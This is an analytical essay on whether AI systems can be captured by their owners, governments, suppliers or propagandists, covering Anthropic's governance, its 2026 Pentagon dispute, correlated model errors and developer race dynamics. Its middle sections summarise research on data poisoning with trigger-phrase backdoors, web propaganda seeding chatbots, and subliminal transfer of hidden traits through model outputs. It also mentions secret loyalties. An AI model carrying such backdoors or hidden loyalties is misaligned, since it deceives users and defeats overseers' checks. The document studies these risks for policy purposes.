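Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that rents from AI may not be large yet. The company had an operating loss of 567 million dollars, after a profit of 974 million in the second quarter. Revenue was 17 billion, up from 1.4 billion a year earlier, but operating expenses were 17.5 billion. Nolan reports that the company mainly blamed the loss on computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts, and that it also recorded 2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges and pay in shares, its margin was 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent.

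There were also signs of competition. Price cuts on new models and customer discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the revenue came from usage charges and a smaller part from subscriptions. Customers who pay by usage can move some of their work elsewhere without cancelling anything.

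A company that loses money today can still be valuable to control. Korinek and Vipra compare AI developers with the internet platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years because each hoped to be the one that survived and earned monopoly rents. Suppose five developers each have a one-in-five chance of a monopoly worth $1,000 billion. Each could rationally lose up to $200 billion pursuing it, so together the five might spend the prize's entire value. This resembles a lobbying contest, except that people can use the models in the meantime.

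Anthropic has committed to about 895 billion dollars of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company must expect to grow a great deal. But the commitments are much better evidence of expected revenue than of expected rent, and they do not prove that the company expects a monopoly. A supermarket chain, for example, may plan hundreds of new shops while expecting to earn only a few pence on each pound of sales.

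### Control without ownership

Control of an AI system can be worth much more to a politician than to an investor. Suppose an assistant has 40 million users who vote, and its owner makes a profit of 1 dollar a year from each, or 40 million dollars in total. If a slight bias in the assistant's answers about politics changed the vote of one user in 200, those 200,000 votes could decide a close election. These numbers are invented, and the effect might be much smaller, but it does not depend on the assistant's profit margin. Grok's owner could influence what Grok wrote about politics whether or not Grok made money.

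Competition is also a weaker check on this kind of influence than on prices, because a user who would cancel over a 5-dollar price rise may never notice a change in how her assistant describes a candidate. Five assistants instead of one would still reduce the number of people each captor could reach, as long as the five did not share the same bias.

A person can control a company without owning much of it. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a plan with five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale. Seven people, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, will hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power through a single special share, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Dina (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic plans supervoting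 shares for its founders*, that Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of the company. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which they can do without losing that vote (Lichtenberg, 2026).

In general, separating control from ownership changes what misuse costs the person in charge. Suppose someone who controls a company owns a fraction $f$ of it. He could bias its AI system in a way that gives him a private benefit $B$ but reduces the company's value by $L$. He comes out ahead if

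$$B > fL.$$

If the person who controls an AI company owns all of it, a bias that destroys a billion dollars of its value costs him a billion. If he owns 2 per cent, it costs him 20 million, and other shareholders bear the rest. The smaller his stake, the smaller the private or political benefit needed to make the bias tempting.

The same separation can also keep worse actors from gaining control of an objective. Nobody can take over Anthropic by buying its shares on the stock exchange, and investors who want faster profits cannot outvote the founders. The founders' control is also limited, because a separate trust elects most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). According to Lichtenberg, the trustees cannot directly own company stock, and the founders lose their voting control if fewer than three of them remain in their holding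 company for 90 days.

Someone who wanted to capture Claude's objective would therefore have to consider the founders, the trust, the directors and the staff who train the model. This group resembles the committee that Congleton found less attractive to lobbyists than a single ruler. How much protection it gives depends on whether its members would oppose one another, which a share structure cannot guarantee. If the founders and trustees were captured together, ordinary shareholders would not have enough votes to remove them.

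### One supplier behind many developers

A *chokepoint* is an input that every producer needs and that one or very few suppliers control. Competition among developers does not weaken it. Five rival developers could have different owners and objectives and still all need chips printed on ASML's machines and packaged by TSMC.

Akimitsu shows that a chokepoint can give a supplier a lot of power without affecting prices much. When the price of an input rises by 1 per cent, the cost of the final product rises by 1 per cent times the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold increase in its price would add less than 1 per cent. But without gallium there may be no chip at all, so the supplier's power comes from being able to refuse to sell.

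China has already used this power with gallium. It required export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. A government that controlled a more specialised input could threaten every AI developer at once and demand something other than money, such as access to models or a change in what those models refuse to do.

A supplier of chips or metals could use such a threat to delay a rival more easily than to dictate how an assistant weighs people's interests. A government can count the machines that cross its border, but a supplier has no easy way to check which objective a developer has trained into a model. Buyers will also look for alternatives once they feel threatened. No comparable substitute is ready for ASML's machines, but Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing processing of aluminium and zinc ores could yield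 five times as much gallium as the world now produces, if companies installed the equipment to recover it.

Competition authorities can do little about most of these chokepoints. An American agency can block a merger between two developers, but it cannot create a second maker of advanced lithography machines in the Netherlands or order a Chinese refinery to sell. Governments therefore rely mainly on export controls and subsidies, which give politicians more to decide and companies more to lobby for.

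### Why a few large companies lobby more easily

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones because free riding is less of a problem for them.

Suppose a rule that keeps out new AI developers would be worth 100 million dollars to the existing ones, and a successful campaign for it costs 15 million. If there are 20 equal developers, each would gain only 5 million, and none would pay for the campaign alone. If there are five, each would gain 20 million, and any of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. In an unequal market, a developer with a 40 per cent share would gain 40 million and might pay for the campaign even if 50 small rivals contributed nothing.

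Concentration can therefore raise the political threat by increasing the rent from a favourable rule and making it easier to organise a campaign for it. The OECD warns that dominant firms operating at several stages of AI production could unduly influence the regulations that apply to them.

AI companies and their investors have already spent heavily on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than 100 million dollars that favours light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. The Tullock paradox suggests that such sums are a poor guide to the size of the prize. Some of the donors may also believe that their preferred rules would be best for everyone.

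The two funds have different goals, so they may partly offset each other, like the opposing lobbies in Redoano's model. That is an advantage of having several developers with different views, but it would disappear on any question where the large developers agreed, such as a licensing rule whose costs they could all afford but a newcomer could not.

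## Can many AI systems be captured at once?

One actor can capture several AI systems at once if it has power over all their makers or can tamper with a component the systems share. Even without such power, an actor that needs only one system gains from having several to choose from, because it can go to whichever maker will cooperate.

Suppose each of $n$ developers independently has a chance $p$ of giving in to a demand. The chance that all of them give in is $p^n$, and the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^n$. With five developers and $p = 0.5$, a politician who wants a story kept out of every assistant needs all five to give in, and succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. An agency that wants one system for a task most developers dislike needs only one to give in, and succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. With a single developer, both would succeed half the time. Splitting the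 planner therefore makes it much harder to get every developer to give in, but much easier to get at least one to.

### The Pentagon's demand

In 2026 the United States government and Anthropic fought over a demand of the second kind. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

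That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so all suppliers faced the same demand.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns understandable but told them he had "many other vendors to choose from". If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

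Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor's contract.

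The formal designation is dated 3 March. The next morning the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

### Who was capturing whom?

Each side accused the other of something close to capture. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that such decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to unelected technology executives. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its two limits, which would be a serious problem in the middle of a battle. The radio station WFMD reported that a Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. On this account, the dispute was about who makes operational decisions, not about any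 government plan to do what Anthropic feared.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, put the government's case more moderately. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer was also the only outsider to file a brief for the government in the appeal. About 15 groups filed briefs for Anthropic, including a group of OpenAI and Google employees.

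Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But it said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still abusive. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government has a good point about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of a software company. But refusing to sell is not a veto as long as there are other sellers, because the Pentagon could still use another company's model for anything the law allowed. Refusal becomes more like a veto once soldiers are already using a system that includes Claude. A supplier that objected then could leave them without a tool they had planned around, even if it had many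 competitors.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the first designation. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic could access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public, and she ruled against the orders to federal agencies and contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

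On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied a 2018 law that covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to call Anthropic an adversary. The majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

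Lin drew weaker conclusions from some of the same history. One of the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

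On free speech, the D.C. majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges said the president and the secretary must weigh that risk against the risks of fewer constraints, according to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

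Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

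### Did competition help Anthropic or the Pentagon?

Competition helped Anthropic to refuse. It had many other customers, so it could survive losing the Pentagon's business, and people who approved could reward it by switching to Claude. There is only weak evidence that users did switch. ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell from more than 50 per cent in January to 46.4 per cent on 31 May, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). Claude had 10.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 27.7 per cent, according to *Доля ChatGPT на рынке ИИ-помощников впервые упала ниже 50%* (2026), from the Russian technology site Ferra.ru.

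We cannot tell from these figures why people left. ChatGPT also introduced advertising that year, and Gemini may have taken many of the users. ChatGPT's share could also have fallen while its number of users grew, if the whole market was expanding. If ChatGPT began the year at 51 per cent, it lost about a tenth of its share for all reasons combined, so the dispute can hardly have caused a mass departure.

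By contrast, more than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner switched from Claude to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Competition also helped the Pentagon, which had a deal with OpenAI the same day. Replacing the software took longer, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Around April, the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's Mythos despite the president's order, which Lin had by then suspended. Users put up with a captured system if it is enough better than the alternatives, and a government will probably put up with a supplier's terms for the same reason. Anthropic's power to refuse therefore came partly from being ahead, and a developer with an average model would have had less.

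The supply chain designation went well beyond buying from somebody else. Let $C$ be the value of a government contract to a developer, $G$ the business it gains from people who approve of its refusal, $v$ what it would pay to keep its principles, and $P$ any further punishment. It refuses if

$$G + v > C + P.$$

Suppose the contract is worth 200 million dollars and refusing brings in 300 million from other customers. Without punishment, even a developer with no principles would refuse. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If the punishment $P$ is 2 billion dollars, the developer refuses only if it values its principles at more than 1.9 billion.

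The government also needs to punish only one company for the others to notice. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate. Neither group proved that another developer had changed its terms out of fear. But such a threat could reach every developer at once, however many there are. A legal limit on $P$ weakens the threat, so the courts' disagreement may matter more for plural systems than the exact number of suppliers.

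### Conditions on every supplier

A government can also influence many systems by setting the same purchasing condition for all of them. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts and that are neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

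The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They must write the two principles into new contracts for language models and collect documents from each supplier, including its acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, a supplier that breaks the principles and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

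Supporters can fairly describe this as a rule against capture, since it forbids developers to slip their own politics into tools that civil servants use. But somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. The order's own example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration opposes, and a later administration could choose a different example. Under either administration, every supplier would have to satisfy the same officials. The order limits this power somewhat by letting suppliers show compliance through documents, such as their instructions to the model and their test results, without handing over the model itself.

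Whether such a condition affects the public depends on whether developers make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Suppose a separate version costs 50 million dollars a year. A developer would give everyone the government's version if doing so lost it 10 million in other sales, but would pay for two versions if it lost 100 million. The changes most likely to spread from government to public models are therefore those that ordinary users do not notice or do not mind.

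### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Many systems can also go wrong together without anyone giving orders. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied what happens when several employers rank job applicants with the same algorithm. They took the word monoculture from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every field has the same variety. They found that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall, even if no disaster strikes and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

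In a hypothetical example, two firms each hire one person from hundreds of applicants, only one of whom is outstanding. The firms choose in random order. A human recruiter identifies the outstanding applicant 60 per cent of the time, and the two firms' recruiters make mistakes independently. Software identifies her 80 per cent of the time, but both firms would see the same ranking, and if the software misses her, it ranks her far down.

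| Method | Chance that someone hires her | Each firm's chance of hiring her |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use recruiters | 84% | 42% |
| One uses software, the other a recruiter | 92% | 56% (software), 36% (recruiter) |
| Both firms use software | 80% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the software, whatever its competitor does. But if both use it, the applicant's chance of a job falls from 84 to 80 per cent, because a second recruiter might hire her after the first rejects her, while a second copy of the software would reject her again. Both firms are also worse off than when they relied on recruiters.

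The shared software also makes capture easier. Somebody who wanted to keep her out of work would have had to influence two recruiters, but now needs to tamper with only one program.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying from different developers might not avoid this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models, using answers from two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time.

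Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made very similar errors even when they came from different developers. Having several frontier models may therefore be a weaker guard against shared mistakes than it seems, since the best ones may differ least from one another.

The 60 per cent figure may overstate how alike the models are, because two things could raise agreement even between models that have nothing in common except competence. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and students who have never met also fall for the same trick question. A few answer keys also contain mistakes, so two good models that agree on a "wrong" answer may both be right.

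Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after correcting for accuracy, since two models that are nearly always right will agree for that reason alone. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. When one model graded another's answers, it tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it. A government that used one developer's system to check another's might therefore get a less independent check than it expected.

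Models also respond similarly to questions that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers called time either a river or a weaver. Similar metaphors do little harm, but a society that takes political advice from five assistants may get less variety than five independent advisers would give it.

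### How one change could reach many systems

A component shared by several AI systems can easily matter more than the number of systems that use it. Suppose a captor has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each of five developers, and his attempts are independent. His chance of corrupting all five is 1 in 100,000. If the five also train on a common collection of documents, and he has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting that collection, his chance of reaching every system rises to about 5 per cent, or 5,000 times what it was.

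Developers' training data overlaps because they all draw heavily on the open web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many harmful documents an attacker would need to plant. They trained models of several sizes on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by nonsense. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever the phrase appeared. That number hardly changed with model size, though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but the largest model was still far smaller than a frontier model, and it is probably easier to train a model to produce nonsense after a trigger phrase than to give it a subtle bias about pensions. Developers also filter their data, and different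 filters might catch different pages.

A network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda may have tried something similar on a large scale. It published millions of articles in 2024, although few people read them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in 2025 on false claims that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. Most of those references came up on obscure questions about which reliable sources had written little. The two tests used different questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Both suggest that a propagandist can reach several companies' chatbots through the web, but the second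 suggests that this works mainly on subjects where reliable sources are scarce.

Developers can also make their models alike through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A bias in R1's answers could have spread this way to models originally developed by two other companies.

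A model trained on another model's output may pick up traits that a reader can't see in that output. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a liking for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. A developer who checked the lists by reading them would have found nothing to remove.

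The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student started from different underlying models. Hidden preferences are therefore more likely to spread among the many products built on one open model than between, say, ChatGPT and Claude. A student built on a different model can still copy a bias that is visible in the answers it learns from.

Common standards are a third route, and perhaps the easiest to overlook because they look dull. If five planners with different owners all take the harm done by a tonne of fertiliser from the same official table, the manufacturer only has to get a favourable figure into that table, and having separate planners gives the people downstream no protection on that point. As discussed earlier, splitting a valuable set of systems doesn't reduce lobbying when one campaign can capture them all, and a shared table makes such a campaign possible. A test that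 every developer tries to pass can have the same effect. If the test rewards a particular view of a disputed question, developers who never speak to one another may all train their models toward that view.

Shared standards also have benefits. Five different tables might contain five sets of mistakes, and a patient would not want each hospital's AI to use its own units for drug doses. It probably makes sense to share a standard but let outsiders see who wrote it, what evidence they used, and who asked for changes.

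### Similar answers and separate control

AI systems can give similar answers without sharing a controller. Two thermometers in one room agree because they both measure the temperature, and breaking one does not affect the other. Likewise, if five assistants say that smoking causes cancer, their agreement is no reason to suspect that someone controls them all. To find out whether systems share a controller, we have to check what happens to the others when somebody changes one of them.

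By that test, today's leading assistants are more separate than their answers suggest. Elon Musk can change Grok without changing Claude or Gemini. A company that inherits a bias can remove it if it knows the bias is there. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Models that agree on facts can still weigh people's interests differently, as the allocators in Shi and colleagues' experiment did.

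Different answers also don't guarantee separate control. Two models may differ in style and opinion while their makers depend on the same chip supplier, answer to the same government and face the same clause in their contracts. The Pentagon made its "any lawful use" demand of every company that wanted to sell it AI, regardless of how their models' answers differed.

Similarity can even help people catch a captor. If five assistants normally give nearly the same pension advice and one starts recommending a particular fund, a journalist who compares them will notice. If their advice had always varied widely, she might put the change down to style. But the comparison works only if the captor has tampered with one system. If he has tampered with the data or the table behind all five, they will still agree, and she may take that as a sign that the advice is sound.

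## Do competing AI developers race each other into cutting safety?

Competition gives AI developers a reason to cut safety, especially if they believe that the first to build a very powerful system will end up in charge. If several systems would survive side by side, a developer loses less by coming second and has less reason to hurry. In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies described strong pressure not to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive also described companies copying one another's safety practices. These accounts don't establish whether competition has made AI safer or more dangerous overall.

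### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

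Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at $1-e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ is *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

$\mu$ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If the strongest possible team takes every precaution, the weakest can draw level by taking none when $\mu$ is 1, but closes only a tenth of the gap in skill when $\mu$ is 10.

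In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of $n$ teams cuts its safety by a small amount $\epsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\epsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team had a chance of $1/n$ of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

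$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If this comes to more than 1, the team takes every precaution.

With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both would be better off taking every precaution, which would raise each team's chance of a safe victory from 25 to 50 per cent. But either team could then gain by cutting its safety to 0.8 while the other stayed at 1, which would raise its chance of winning to 68 per cent and its chance of a safe victory to about 54 per cent.

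Teams that know more behave differently. If each knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses a safety of $x/(en-e+1)$, so weak teams gamble more than strong ones. If everybody's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the second:

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

A leader who took more precautions than this would give the second team a reason to drop its own and overtake.

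| What the teams know | Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams | Two less hostile teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1-\frac{\mu}{en}$ | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Their own capability | $1-\frac{\mu n}{(n+1)(en-e+1)}$ | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | $1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$ | 67% | 83% | 42% |

*Here $\mu$ is 1, and enmity is 1 except in the last column, where it is 0.5. The formulas apply when $\mu$ is small. The 42 per cent comes from a longer formula.*

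Less hostile teams are always at least as safe as more hostile ones, and teams that know nothing about capabilities are always at least as safe as teams that know something. AI companies publish test scores with most new models, which puts them closer to the bottom row than the top, though they can hide from rivals how capable their unreleased models are.

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With $\mu = 5$ and an enmity of 0.5, the risk in that case falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

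Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, the opposite of what the argument about capture implies. But merging looks safer in their model partly because of what the model leaves out. In the model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution, because the only drawback of precautions is slower development. A real monopolist might still skip expensive tests, or somebody might capture it. The model also leaves out customers who prefer a safe product and courts that hold careless developers liable.

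### What second place is worth

Enmity covers both any hatred between developers and how much a developer loses when another comes first. That loss depends on what the winner can do to the losers.

By the first formula, teams that know nothing take every precaution when $e$ is no more than $\mu/n$. With $\mu = 1$, two teams do so if each values a rival's success at least half as much as its own, and five teams do so if each values it at least 80 per cent as much. Five developers who all expect to stay in business could therefore be safer than two who each expect to lose everything if the other wins.

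If the developer that wins the race becomes the single planner, competition only decides who gets that position. Suppose five developers have equal chances of winning, and control of the eventual planner is worth $100 billion. Control of each developer is then worth $20 billion before the race is decided, so the five together are worth $100 billion, and dividing the field has not reduced the total value of capture. A captor could also wait until one developer had an 80 per cent chance of winning, when control of it would be worth $80 billion, and ignore the others. Users can now protect themselves by switching between assistants, but they would lose that protection as soon as one developer won.

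If several systems last, a developer gains much less by being first. In the earlier example with exit, each of five systems was worth 10 to whoever controlled it. Being first might make one worth 12, so a developer who cut safety to win the race would risk a disaster for an extra 2. A captor who backed the winner would still control only one of several systems.

### Can the leader shut the others out?

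Whether several systems last depends first on how far ahead the leader is and how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every $d$ months and the nearest rival is $L$ months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

A three-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every three months, eight times if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubles every week. Calendar time can therefore be a misleading measure of a lead, because three months may be a small advantage one year and an overwhelming one the next.

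AI systems that help build better AI systems could repeatedly shorten the doubling time. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case growth slows and the followers catch up. For several years, training time was also a limit, because a developer that needs months to train each model can't go through many generations during a short lead.

That limit looked weaker by late 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. OpenAI's data show a remarkable acceleration in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). The researcher Paul Christiano has warned that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months (Mowshowitz,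 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*), though many others are sceptical.

The leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Even a much more capable leader would have to turn its advantage into control before the others caught up. Sabotaging a rival's computers might take days, while winning elections or buying up most of the world's chips would take years. How much a short lead is worth depends on the balance between attack and defence. If a developer with a slightly weaker system can protect its computers, the leader may never be able to shut it out. Weaker developers could also join forces. A leader with 40 per cent of the world's computing power would be stronger than any of three rivals with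 20 per cent each, but weaker than all three together.

Keeping developers close together protects plurality but leaves each of them less room for caution. In the model with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.8 allows 0.8. But a longer lead also gives the leader more time to shut the others out. The way to ease this trade-off is to make coming second less harmful to a developer, so that even a narrow lead allows more safety. Good defences against sabotage might do this, because a developer that expects to survive a rival's success has less to fear from it.

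### One western project or several?

Some proposals would merge the western companies' most advanced work into a single project, perhaps under the United States government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with keeping several projects in terms of racing, power and security.

A single project would have no western rivals to race, though teams inside it might still compete with one another. With several projects, regulation could restrain the race, and competition might encourage some safety work. A merger's effect on the race with China is less clear. Combining all the western computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution later. But a large government project could be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own projects. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they might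 also find it hard to pause at the crucial moment.

A single project would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts could expose wrongdoing, and the project would face less pressure to sell its best systems to the public. It would probably also be closer to the government, because a president has time to deal with only so many companies. Forethought thinks insiders could more easily give a single project's AI a secret loyalty to themselves, which would be the purest form of capture. Rules could require the project to share its models and submit to outside checks. But a government could repeal those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

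It is also unclear whether one project would be more secure than several. A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend and could get more help from government security agencies, but it would also be a more tempting target. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

Forethought is very uncertain about the balance but concludes that a merger is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. It puts the risk of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent, and a reader with a much higher estimate could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that merging the projects removes a fifth of that risk but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. A reader who puts the risk of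 losing control at 10 per cent should then keep several projects, because merging them would remove 2 points of risk and add 3. A reader who puts it at 50 per cent should merge them, because that would remove 10 points and add 3.

The report also argues that the choice between one project and several matters less than how well people design either. For example, a single project could be limited to training and testing base models, which private companies would then adapt and sell. That would keep some competition for users, but every company's product would inherit whatever the project's staff had trained into the base model.

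### When the racers are countries

Countries can't merge with their rivals as companies can, and they may fear a rival's victory more. People who want the United States to race usually argue that superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at almost every task) would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes racing a mistake.

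If China believed that an American AI could soon disable China's nuclear weapons, it would have a strong reason to attack the data centres first. It might instead steal the model, but security good enough to prevent theft would make an attack more tempting. Such a sudden military advantage would require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving people little time to learn how to control it. The few people who controlled the AI would also have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could create the single planner that Americans feared China would build.

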